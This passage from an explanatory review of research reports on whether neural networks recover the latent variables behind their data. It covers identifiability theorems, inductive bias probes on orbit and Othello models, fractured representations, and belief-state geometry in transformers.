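But the matrix $A$ is unknown, and it mixes the entries for all the concepts. It can also have more columns than rows, in which case many different lists $\ell(x)$ give the same activations. To separate the concepts, Liu, Gao and colleagues also assume that only a few are active in any one text. The separation depends on this assumption, which next-token training does not guarantee.

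In practice, separation works better for some concepts than for others. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues applied their own method to Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, after 20,000 training steps. The method's correlation score was 0.88 for the concept that links adjectives to adverbs ending in "-ly", but only 0.49 for the one that links countries to capitals.

The formula in *Concept Component Analysis* holds under three conditions. One is that tokens have varied output weights, which is easy to satisfy. Another is that the text nearly determines the value of every concept. "She waited by the bank" fails this condition because "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution.

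The remaining condition is harder to reconcile with language. It requires that, as the text comes closer to determining the concepts, any two next tokens give almost the same evidence about them. Liu, Gao and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single token usually relates to only a few concepts. But "was" and "is" almost always indicate different tenses, and a difference in one concept is enough to keep two distributions over all the concepts far apart. The condition therefore seems to fail for some of the most common words in English.

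*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) starts from prediction instead of concepts. Suppose a short list of numbers $T$, computed from the text so far, determines the probabilities of the next token. A model can then predict as well as possible by storing $T$ or any invertible linear transformation of it, since the output weights can undo the transformation. $T$ need not consist of concepts that people could name. It can also lack information that matters only later in the text, because it only has to determine the probabilities of the next token.

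### Recovering only some of the concepts

A photograph may depend on a thousand latent variables even if a researcher cares about only five. So in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover only chosen concepts. They assume the data have an underlying code in which each of these concepts corresponds to a direction, but they do not claim that this code is the true mechanism behind the data.

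The method needs one general data set and several filtered ones, such as a collection of mostly dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise, as long as its errors follow a bell curve. If the filtered sets differ enough, $n + 2$ data sets are typically enough to recover $n$ concepts. Recovering every latent variable would take roughly as many data sets as there are variables, or about a thousand. The theorem covers only the chosen concepts, whose values the method recovers up to a shift and a change of scale.

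Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to satisfy their core assumptions, but they do not test this. They assume that a language model represents truthfulness as a direction, because earlier experiments suggested this. They shifted the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, towards truthful answers. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, while a shift in a random direction gave 25.8%. The experiment shows that the direction affects the answers, but it cannot confirm that training recovered truthfulness for the reasons in the theorem, because the researchers assumed the recovery.

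*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions and relies on differences between classes. In its example, sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", only sharks have "predator" and "sleek body", and only turtles have "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the other concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean", but not from each other. Separating those two would take another class that has one but not the other. With enough such differences, every concept that varies between classes is recoverable, up to order and an invertible function of that concept alone. Recovering lighting, which doesn't depend on the kind of animal, requires further conditions.

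This result is more relevant to generative models than the theorems about encoders are, because it applies to any model of the assumed structure that matches the distribution of pictures in each class. However, the model must also have no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has, and training only for a good fit doesn't impose this limit.

### How real training compares with the assumptions

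These theorems generally assume that training fits the data perfectly. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, show that an almost perfect fit can be much less informative. They study whether models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence recover the probability of every complete sequence. Their theorems don't involve concepts, but their main example includes an unobserved variable, whether a document is code or prose.

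Suppose that half the documents are code, but the model treats code as nine times as common as prose. When a document is entirely hidden, this error adds 0.51 to the model's average loss. When the visible part shows with 99.9% certainty whether the document is code or prose, the added loss is only about 0.0035 by the paper's formula. The model's estimate of how common code is remains just as wrong, but the loss now provides very little signal for correcting it. Cai and Shi prove that the added loss can shrink exponentially as the visible part grows. Including examples with almost everything hidden restores the signal.

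Even when the process has exactly the form for which the theorem guarantees perfect recovery, finite data and imperfect optimisation can also limit recovery. In simulations of such processes by Reizinger and colleagues, raising the number of latent variables from 5 to 20 reduced the variance explained from 99.8% to 82.1%. Packing the members of each class more tightly, with $\kappa = 50$ instead of 10, reduced it to 65.5%.

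Recovery depends on how the tokens or classes differ, not only on how many there are. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, which is normally enough to solve the equations for $f(x)$. But if a concept never affects the next token's probabilities, $A$ can have zeros in every column for that concept, and the activations then need not reflect it. For pictures, the classes have to differ along every latent variable. A thousand breeds of dog would not help a network recover the dog's position if every breed appeared equally often in every part of the frame.

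Some departures from the assumed form of the process do little harm. When Reizinger and colleagues replaced the assumed distribution around each class point with a normal distribution, the variance explained hardly changed, although it fell to 85.4% with a more sharply peaked one. If some classes are more common than others, each equation in the derivation gains a constant, which only shifts the encoder's output by a fixed amount.

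Other departures matter more. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of a coloured object under a spotlight from ten known latent variables, including the object's position, rotation and colour. They then trained encoders on pairs of these pictures:

| How the related pictures differ | Values the encoder can output | Variance explained by a linear map | Average one-to-one correlation |
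|---|---|---|---|
| Small bell-curve changes in the latent variables | Points in a box, as in the true process | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Small bell-curve changes in the latent variables | Any values | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Small bell-curve changes in the latent variables | Points on a sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Standard image alterations | Points on a sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The last row has the worst linear recovery and is closest to common practice. Researchers usually crop, recolour or otherwise alter a picture to make a related one, and then place the outputs on a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning succeeds in many applications because it approximately inverts the process that generated the data. Their results support this for pairs like those in the theorem, but much less for the pairs that people normally use.

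Nobody can run the same check on ordinary photographs, because their true latent variables are unknown. At least one of those variables, an object's rotation, clearly doesn't have the shape the theorems assume. An object that turns through 360 degrees ends up where it started, so its rotation cannot correspond to a straight line. For this reason, Reizinger and colleagues left periodic variables such as orientation out of their DisLib tests.

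### From encoders and classifiers to generators

The derivation for classifiers also applies to language models, because predicting a token is a classification task, but it covers only the final activations. Researchers often probe earlier layers, where two models could do quite different computations and still produce identical outputs.

Diffusion models fit the theorems less well because they have no layer that scores a set of alternatives, so there are no equations to subtract from each other. Training minimizes a squared error, so the best possible prediction is the probability-weighted average of all the noise that could have produced the noisy picture. This determines what the network should output for each input, but not the activations in between.

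Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* that generating pictures can help a system recover concepts. They focus on recognising new combinations, such as a penguin in a desert after seeing penguins only on ice. One approach is to train an encoder and hope that it generalises to such combinations. The other is to train a decoder, which generates pictures from latent variables, and invert it by finding the latent variables that reproduce a given picture.

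The advantage of the decoder is easiest to see if each picture is the sum of a part that depends on the animal and a part that depends on the background. Then

$$G(\text{penguin, desert}) = G(\text{penguin, ice}) + G(\text{camel, desert}) - G(\text{camel, ice})$$

If a decoder has the same additive structure and draws the three pictures on the right correctly, it must also draw the new one correctly. Real pictures are not additive, because an animal hides part of its background, so Brady and colleagues also allow limited interactions between concepts. Researchers can build this kind of structure into a decoder before training, but Brady and colleagues prove that the corresponding restriction on an encoder depends on the geometry of the unseen pictures, which the training data leave out.

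In the experiments with realistic renderings of animals, all models recognised familiar combinations almost perfectly, but encoders trained from scratch did poorly on new pairings of animal and background. Their accuracy improved when the researchers trained them on new combinations drawn by the decoder, and again when the researchers adjusted the encoder's answer until the decoder reproduced the picture. Encoders pretrained on very large collections of pictures also did well, without inverting a decoder. When the new combinations were pairs of animals that did not overlap, every method was nearly perfect.

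So the word "required" in the title is defensible only with the qualification "data-efficient", and only for a guarantee that rests on built-in structure. The argument also assumes that the decoder has already recovered the concepts in familiar combinations, so it explains how recovery could extend to new combinations but not why training recovers the concepts in the first place. These decoders also receive each concept in a separate slot, whereas a diffusion model starts from a noisy picture and a language model from text.

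None of the theorems shows that the recovered variables affect what a generative model produces. The example with three classes comes closest to showing use, because its final layer has only two activations and both are needed to get the class probabilities right. Most networks have many more activations than that. The encoders in the DisLib tests, for instance, had 512 for a handful of latent variables.

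Hong proves that a perfect language model with spare capacity can contain an inert representation. The model's state consists of $T$, which determines the next token's probabilities, and $s$, which the output weights do not use. Like the activation $b$ in the denoised circle example, $s$ can be decodable without affecting the output, and the training loss would not reveal it.

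## Whether accurate outputs show that the process was recovered

Researchers have tested whether accurate outputs show that a model has recovered the process that produced its data. In some experiments, they programmed the process themselves, trained models until their predictions were almost perfect, and then checked what the models had learned about the process. In others, they compared the internals of networks with identical outputs. In both kinds of experiment, accurate outputs were weak evidence about a model's internals.

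Much of this work is about whether a model has a *world model*, an internal model of the states and rules behind the data. A chess model, for example, could track the position of every piece, or it could rely only on patterns in the order of moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that models trained on large collections of chess games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. It adds that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token, does not measure whether the model's world model is sound.

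### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with the step from Kepler to Newton. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very precisely. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned Newton's laws should easily learn other quantities that depend on them, such as the force on a planet.

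Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, does not read activations as an ordinary probe does. It examines how a model generalises after a little extra training. The researcher first proposes a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input to a state. In one of their examples, a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay. The input is the sequence of moves so far, and the state is the counter's current position. The test then has five steps:

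1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, by flipping a coin.
2. Make a small data set of inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this data set, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new labels and a new copy, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. A small data set can leave some states without a label, so they don't score the predictions as right or wrong. They ask whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. If $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the two measures are

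$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

Four inputs are enough to see how the measures work. The sequences RRL and R both end at position 2, and RR and RRRL both end at position 3. Suppose that model A generalises by position, model B by the last move, and model C by which moves are legal next. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same moves, so model C cannot tell them apart and has to guess when their labels differ. The table lists possible predictions for RRL and R, then for RR and RRRL:

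| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Model A (position) | Model B (last move) | Model C (legal moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0, 0 0 | 0 0, 0 0 | 0 0, 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0, 1 1 | 0 1, 1 0 | 1 1, 1 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1, 0 0 | 1 0, 0 1 | 0 0, 0 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1, 1 1 | 1 1, 1 1 | 1 1, 1 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Model B gives inputs at the same position the same prediction in only two of the four rows, so its R-IB is 0.5. Each row has four pairs of one input at position 2 and one at position 3. Model B's predictions match for 12 of these 16 pairs, so its D-IB is 0.25. Model C has a perfect R-IB, but only because it never distinguishes the two positions. Even model A gets a D-IB of 0.5, since coin flips give two states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

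### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to Newton's laws by training a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence recorded the positions of one to ten planets around a sun at regular intervals. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so predicting a planet's next position was a form of next-token prediction.

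The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These vary continuously, so two inputs rarely have exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They fine-tuned both on 100 small data sets whose labels were linear functions of the state. If the transformer generalised by state, it would make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, its predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

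They then tested force directly. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on orbits from our own solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to the predictions. This technique searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, such as

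$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time the researchers applied it to an oracle's predictions, so the procedure can recover the law from predictions that follow it.

The five strange formulas are better evidence that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law than that it had learned five wrong ones. All five came from the same fine-tuned model, and a formula search has to return some formula, so finding cosines of cosines in the results doesn't mean that the transformer computes them.

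The positions may not contain enough information to determine the force, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, yet the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the true force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The results hardly improved, and symbolic regression gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

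A smaller experiment used the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, without explaining what these ten numbers were. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Newton's law was surely in their training data, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise when to apply it. It covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

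### Legal moves instead of states

The line of five positions gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on random sequences of moves, and every network's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. The best network, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All five did better on shorter lines.

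In Othello, which is harder, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The networks learned from 20 million games, written as lists of moves, and their top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An identical transformer that had seen no games before the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining on Othello made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards by this measure.

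Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks behaved like model C, grouping boards by which moves were legal next. To check, they split the D-IB score by whether two different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. All five types of network scored higher when the legal moves differed, both for Othello and for the line. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

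This result fits Hong's argument about next-token prediction, because in random Othello games the next token's probabilities depend only on which moves are legal. A transformer also receives the whole list of moves so far at every step, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board from one move to the next.

But the networks did learn a lot about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict which player had more discs, and the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one without pretraining. Networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe tended to do better on such tasks. Probe scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

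Studies of activations give a more favourable picture of similar models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work in which a transformer first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on such a model's activations could separate legal from illegal moves and identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. A model can represent the board and still fail to use that representation to generalise after a hundred examples of a new task.

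### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

The inductive bias probe changes the model to test it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can destroy the knowledge being tested for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance with a correlation above 0.90, even in conditions outside the training range. Fine-tuning the network could reduce this correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the network discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

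Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that methods based on adapting the model still gave high accuracy on a supernova simulation whose dynamics the original models had failed to learn.

Their result weakens the claim that the orbit model contained nothing like Newton's force. It doesn't show that the model used the force to predict orbits, since a model may represent the force without using it. The result of Vafa and colleagues also still describes how the model learns. Whatever its activations contained beforehand, the transformer could not apply gravity after seeing a few labeled examples, which someone who understands gravity can do.

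### Kepler's process and Newton's process

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the training set-up. They began with how the original transformer represented positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The published model had learned this only roughly. The best linear map from its lists to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters of points. Without an accurate position for the planet, it is hard for a network to compute the distance from the sun, and harder still to compute the force.

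To see what a good map requires, the researchers trained small transformers on a point that swings back and forth along a line. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the unexplained variance was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data multiplied it by about 0.45. Finer bins give more precise predictions, but doubling the number of bins requires more than twice as much data to keep the error the same.

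The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to cope with small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

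Their last change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the network can see. Newton's laws need only two. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx \vec r_t + (\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}) - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of a sun of mass $M$. Kepler's description suggests another method, which is to fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it. The researchers probed the networks for the quantities that each method needs:

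| Context length | $R^2$ for the force and its components | $R^2$ for the size, shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short context represented Newton's quantities almost exactly, and the one with a long context did the same for Kepler's. The long-context network also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Judged by outputs alone, it was the better model, even though it represented force less well.

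The short-context networks had an easier task than the original transformer. Every orbit in these experiments had the same sun, so two positions were enough to determine the next one. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, which cannot be determined from two positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also did not repeat the inductive bias probe or intervene on the activations. They showed that the force can be decoded from the short-context network, but not whether the network would apply it to a new task.

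Their results still show an ambiguity in asking whether a model has recovered "the" process. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa, so each description is an invertible function of the other. By the loosest standard of inversion, a network that has recovered one description has recovered both, but by a stricter standard it may have recovered only one.

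To generate the data, Vafa and colleagues chose the size and elongation of each ellipse at random, then solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Taken literally, the latent variables in their program were closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. The researchers had good reasons to test for Newton's laws, which apply to far more problems, but those reasons came from physics, not from the sequences.

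The two descriptions give different predictions when something changes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's laws would give the planet's new path, while a network that continued the old ellipse would be wrong. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that training on observations puts little pressure on a network to match the causal structure behind them, so a network can fit the data and still fail under interventions.

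Even a simple pattern can have several good explanations. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of the function $|x|$, observed only between −1 and 1. The arms of the V could continue indefinitely, or the V could be one piece of a repeating zigzag. Both explanations are orderly and differ only outside the observed range. Anyone claiming inversion therefore needs to specify the process, the variables and the changes under which the model should still be right.

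### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs agree for every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting how strongly a single neuron responds at each pixel produces another picture.

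The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose the most interesting, and got a new set made by randomly altered versions of the networks behind them. The networks began small and grew over many generations. The second network had an equivalent arrangement of layers and neurons. Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

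The two networks' pictures look identical, but in the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the symmetry appears only in the output. The Picbreeder network generated the training data, so gradient descent matched the data without recovering the organisation of the process that produced it.

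Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept, such as the symmetry of the skull, with several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

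They test for the difference by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. A simplified version of Lehman and Stanley's example shows the idea. Two networks can compute $|x|$ as

$$y = k\,\big[\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = a \max(0, x) + b \max(0, -x).$$

With $k = a = b = 1$, the two networks give the same output for every $x$. Raising $k$ to 1.1 in the first network makes both arms of the V steeper, so the function stays symmetric. Raising $a$ to 1.1 in the second makes only the right arm steeper. The first network represents the symmetry, while the second is symmetric only when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

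Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, but changing any weight in the trained network distorted the picture without any clear meaning. The published examples show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the results for every weight.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned this test into a score. They changed each weight in turn, asked a model that interprets images whether the result still showed a skull, and calculated the share of weights for which it did. Networks trained by gradient descent could develop partly organised internal structure, but only with the right connections and number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. The score is rough because a weight with no effect on the picture also passes.

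The difference affects how well the networks preserve the rest of a picture when one part is changed. Lehman and Stanley fine-tuned both kinds of network on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first to open the mouth and then to close it again. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the skull well, while the trained network's picture had badly deteriorated. But when the researchers trained the networks to paint an X on one side of the face, a change that doesn't fit the Picbreeder network's organisation, neither kind could still draw the original.

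### From one picture to large models

The skull comparison shows that networks with very different internals can produce identical outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens inside a large generative model. Each of these networks draws a single picture, so its training data contain no skulls with open mouths or closed eyes that could show which features vary independently. A generator trained on millions of faces has such examples. The Picbreeder network also had an unusual advantage, because people had selected its ancestors over many generations for producing interesting variations.

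Kumar and colleagues discuss some of these objections. One is that the trained network might look orderly if its activations were described along other directions, just as rotating variables can obscure size and colour. They examined the activations along other directions and also moved the weights in random directions, but the trained network still produced disorderly changes. They also suggest that training one network on many skulls might lead it to unify what it had learned, but they did not try this.

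For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent outputs as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025 an image generator from OpenAI could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They infer that the models had separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. These examples come from a few attempts each, and a model could also fail on ducks or apes for other reasons. They also involve wrong outputs, so they don't test the possibility raised by the skull, that there can be disorder behind perfect outputs.

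GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned a single method of adding or just learned more cases separately. Correct answers are consistent with both, so they cannot refute the hypothesis, and testing it in large models requires examining the internals. They cite an analysis of an Othello model that found many narrow rules, such as one for updating three particular squares after a move on A4. Enough of these rules can still compute the board correctly, so a model could represent the right states but compute them in a fractured way.

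More recent work suggests that gradient descent need not produce fractured representations. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and rebuild the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for activations that were easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had internal representations that followed its symmetry much more closely.

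They also applied the method to a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. Without the added reward, the transformer fitted its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps but got almost every new problem wrong for tens of thousands more. Meanwhile, regular patterns gradually formed in its activations, and after about 79,000 steps it solved at least 99% of the new problems. With the reward, the typical run reached that accuracy in about a twelfth of the steps. For most of the run without the reward, one could tell almost nothing from the transformer's perfect accuracy on the training problems about whether it had learned to divide. Its accuracy on new problems rose only once the regular patterns had formed.

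## Latent variables that can be read from a model's activations

Many researchers probe a model's activations directly, because accurate outputs are weak evidence of what happens inside the model. The clearest results come from artificial data, where researchers know the data-generating process and can calculate in advance what a probe should find.

### Belief states

A hypothetical machine has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a letter, which matches its state with probability 0.8. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer sees only the letters.

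At the start both states are equally likely. If the first letter is a, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

The machine may now switch, so the probability that it is in state A for the next letter is $0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the second letter is also an a, the probability rises to

$$P(A) = \frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

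If the second letter is a b instead, the probability falls to 0.42. It is below one half, even though the observer has seen one letter of each kind, because the machine may have changed state since producing the first letter.

The observer's probabilities for the hidden states make up the belief state. With any number of states, one rule covers both the evidence and the possible switch:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

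Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities before the letter $x$ arrives. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Dividing by $\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}$, the sum of the numerator's entries, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the first a changes $\eta$ from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.74, 0.26)$.

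As with the ball of unknown size and distance, a probe can recover at most this belief. After two a's, a probe could recover the number 0.92 exactly but could not always identify the hidden state correctly.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next letter also computes such beliefs. The residual stream is the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The first process in the paper, Mess3, resembles the example but has three hidden states and three letters. It stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and the letter matches the state with probability 0.85.

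Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter moves every possible belief towards one corner, so it maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Repeating this for every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal, and the theory predicts where in the fractal each sequence belongs.

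The transformer had four layers and 64 activations per position. When Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities, the fractal appeared. It also appeared in the 80% of the data they left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences before fitting, every point landed near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method does not produce the fractal by itself.

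Mess3 has a drawback as a test because the belief and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other. The same is true in the two-state example, where a belief of $b$ in state A implies that the next letter is an a with probability $0.2 + 0.6b$. A probe that finds the belief in Mess3 may therefore have found only the next-letter probabilities, which the network learns to produce anyway.

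Shai and colleagues addressed this with a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose one observer knows that a group of three is about to start, and another knows that a group has just started with 0. Both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, but only the second observer knows that the next two bits will be equal. RRXOR has 36 different belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit.

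The transformer represented them differently. Distances between the beliefs in its activations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The probe needed the activations of all four layers because no single layer contained the whole belief.

Storing such distinctions helps predict later bits, but this transformer, like the Othello one, could have used its earlier input instead. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore produced a linear code that good prediction alone would not have guaranteed.

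Identifiability is a problem here too, because infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same sequences. But they all imply the same probabilities for everything that could come next. Shai and colleagues argue that the data determine these probabilities, and that beliefs about the states of the smallest such machine are a natural way to represent them. So the transformer recovers what the past implies about the future, and it recovers hidden states only as far as they matter for predicting that future.

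### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one letter at a time, while a transformer layer processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 overcome this mismatch.

The attention part of a layer adds up contributions from earlier positions, each with its own weight. In these networks, each letter contributed a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle. The weight shrank by a constant factor with every step back. Theory gives this factor as $1 - 3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The result is approximately

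$$P(S) + \sum_{s} \big[P(S \mid z_s) - P(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. The network starts from what it would believe without any letters and adds a separate correction for each one.

In the two-state example, the factor is 0.8. An a raises the probability of state A by 0.30 when it arrives, and this effect shrinks to $0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.24$ one step later. For an a followed by a b, the sum is $0.5 + 0.24 - 0.30 = 0.44$, close to the correct 0.42. When the letters agree, the sum overshoots. For two a's it is $0.5 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 1.04$, which cannot be a probability. In the trained networks, the second half of the layer, which works on each position separately, transformed these sums into values close to the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this transformation.

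The best evidence for their account is that it predicts where networks with a single set of attention weights fail. When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor $1 - 3x$ is negative, so the weights should alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. In this range, networks with one set represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Networks with two sets recovered the alternating pattern by using vectors that point in opposite directions.

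### Beliefs in language models

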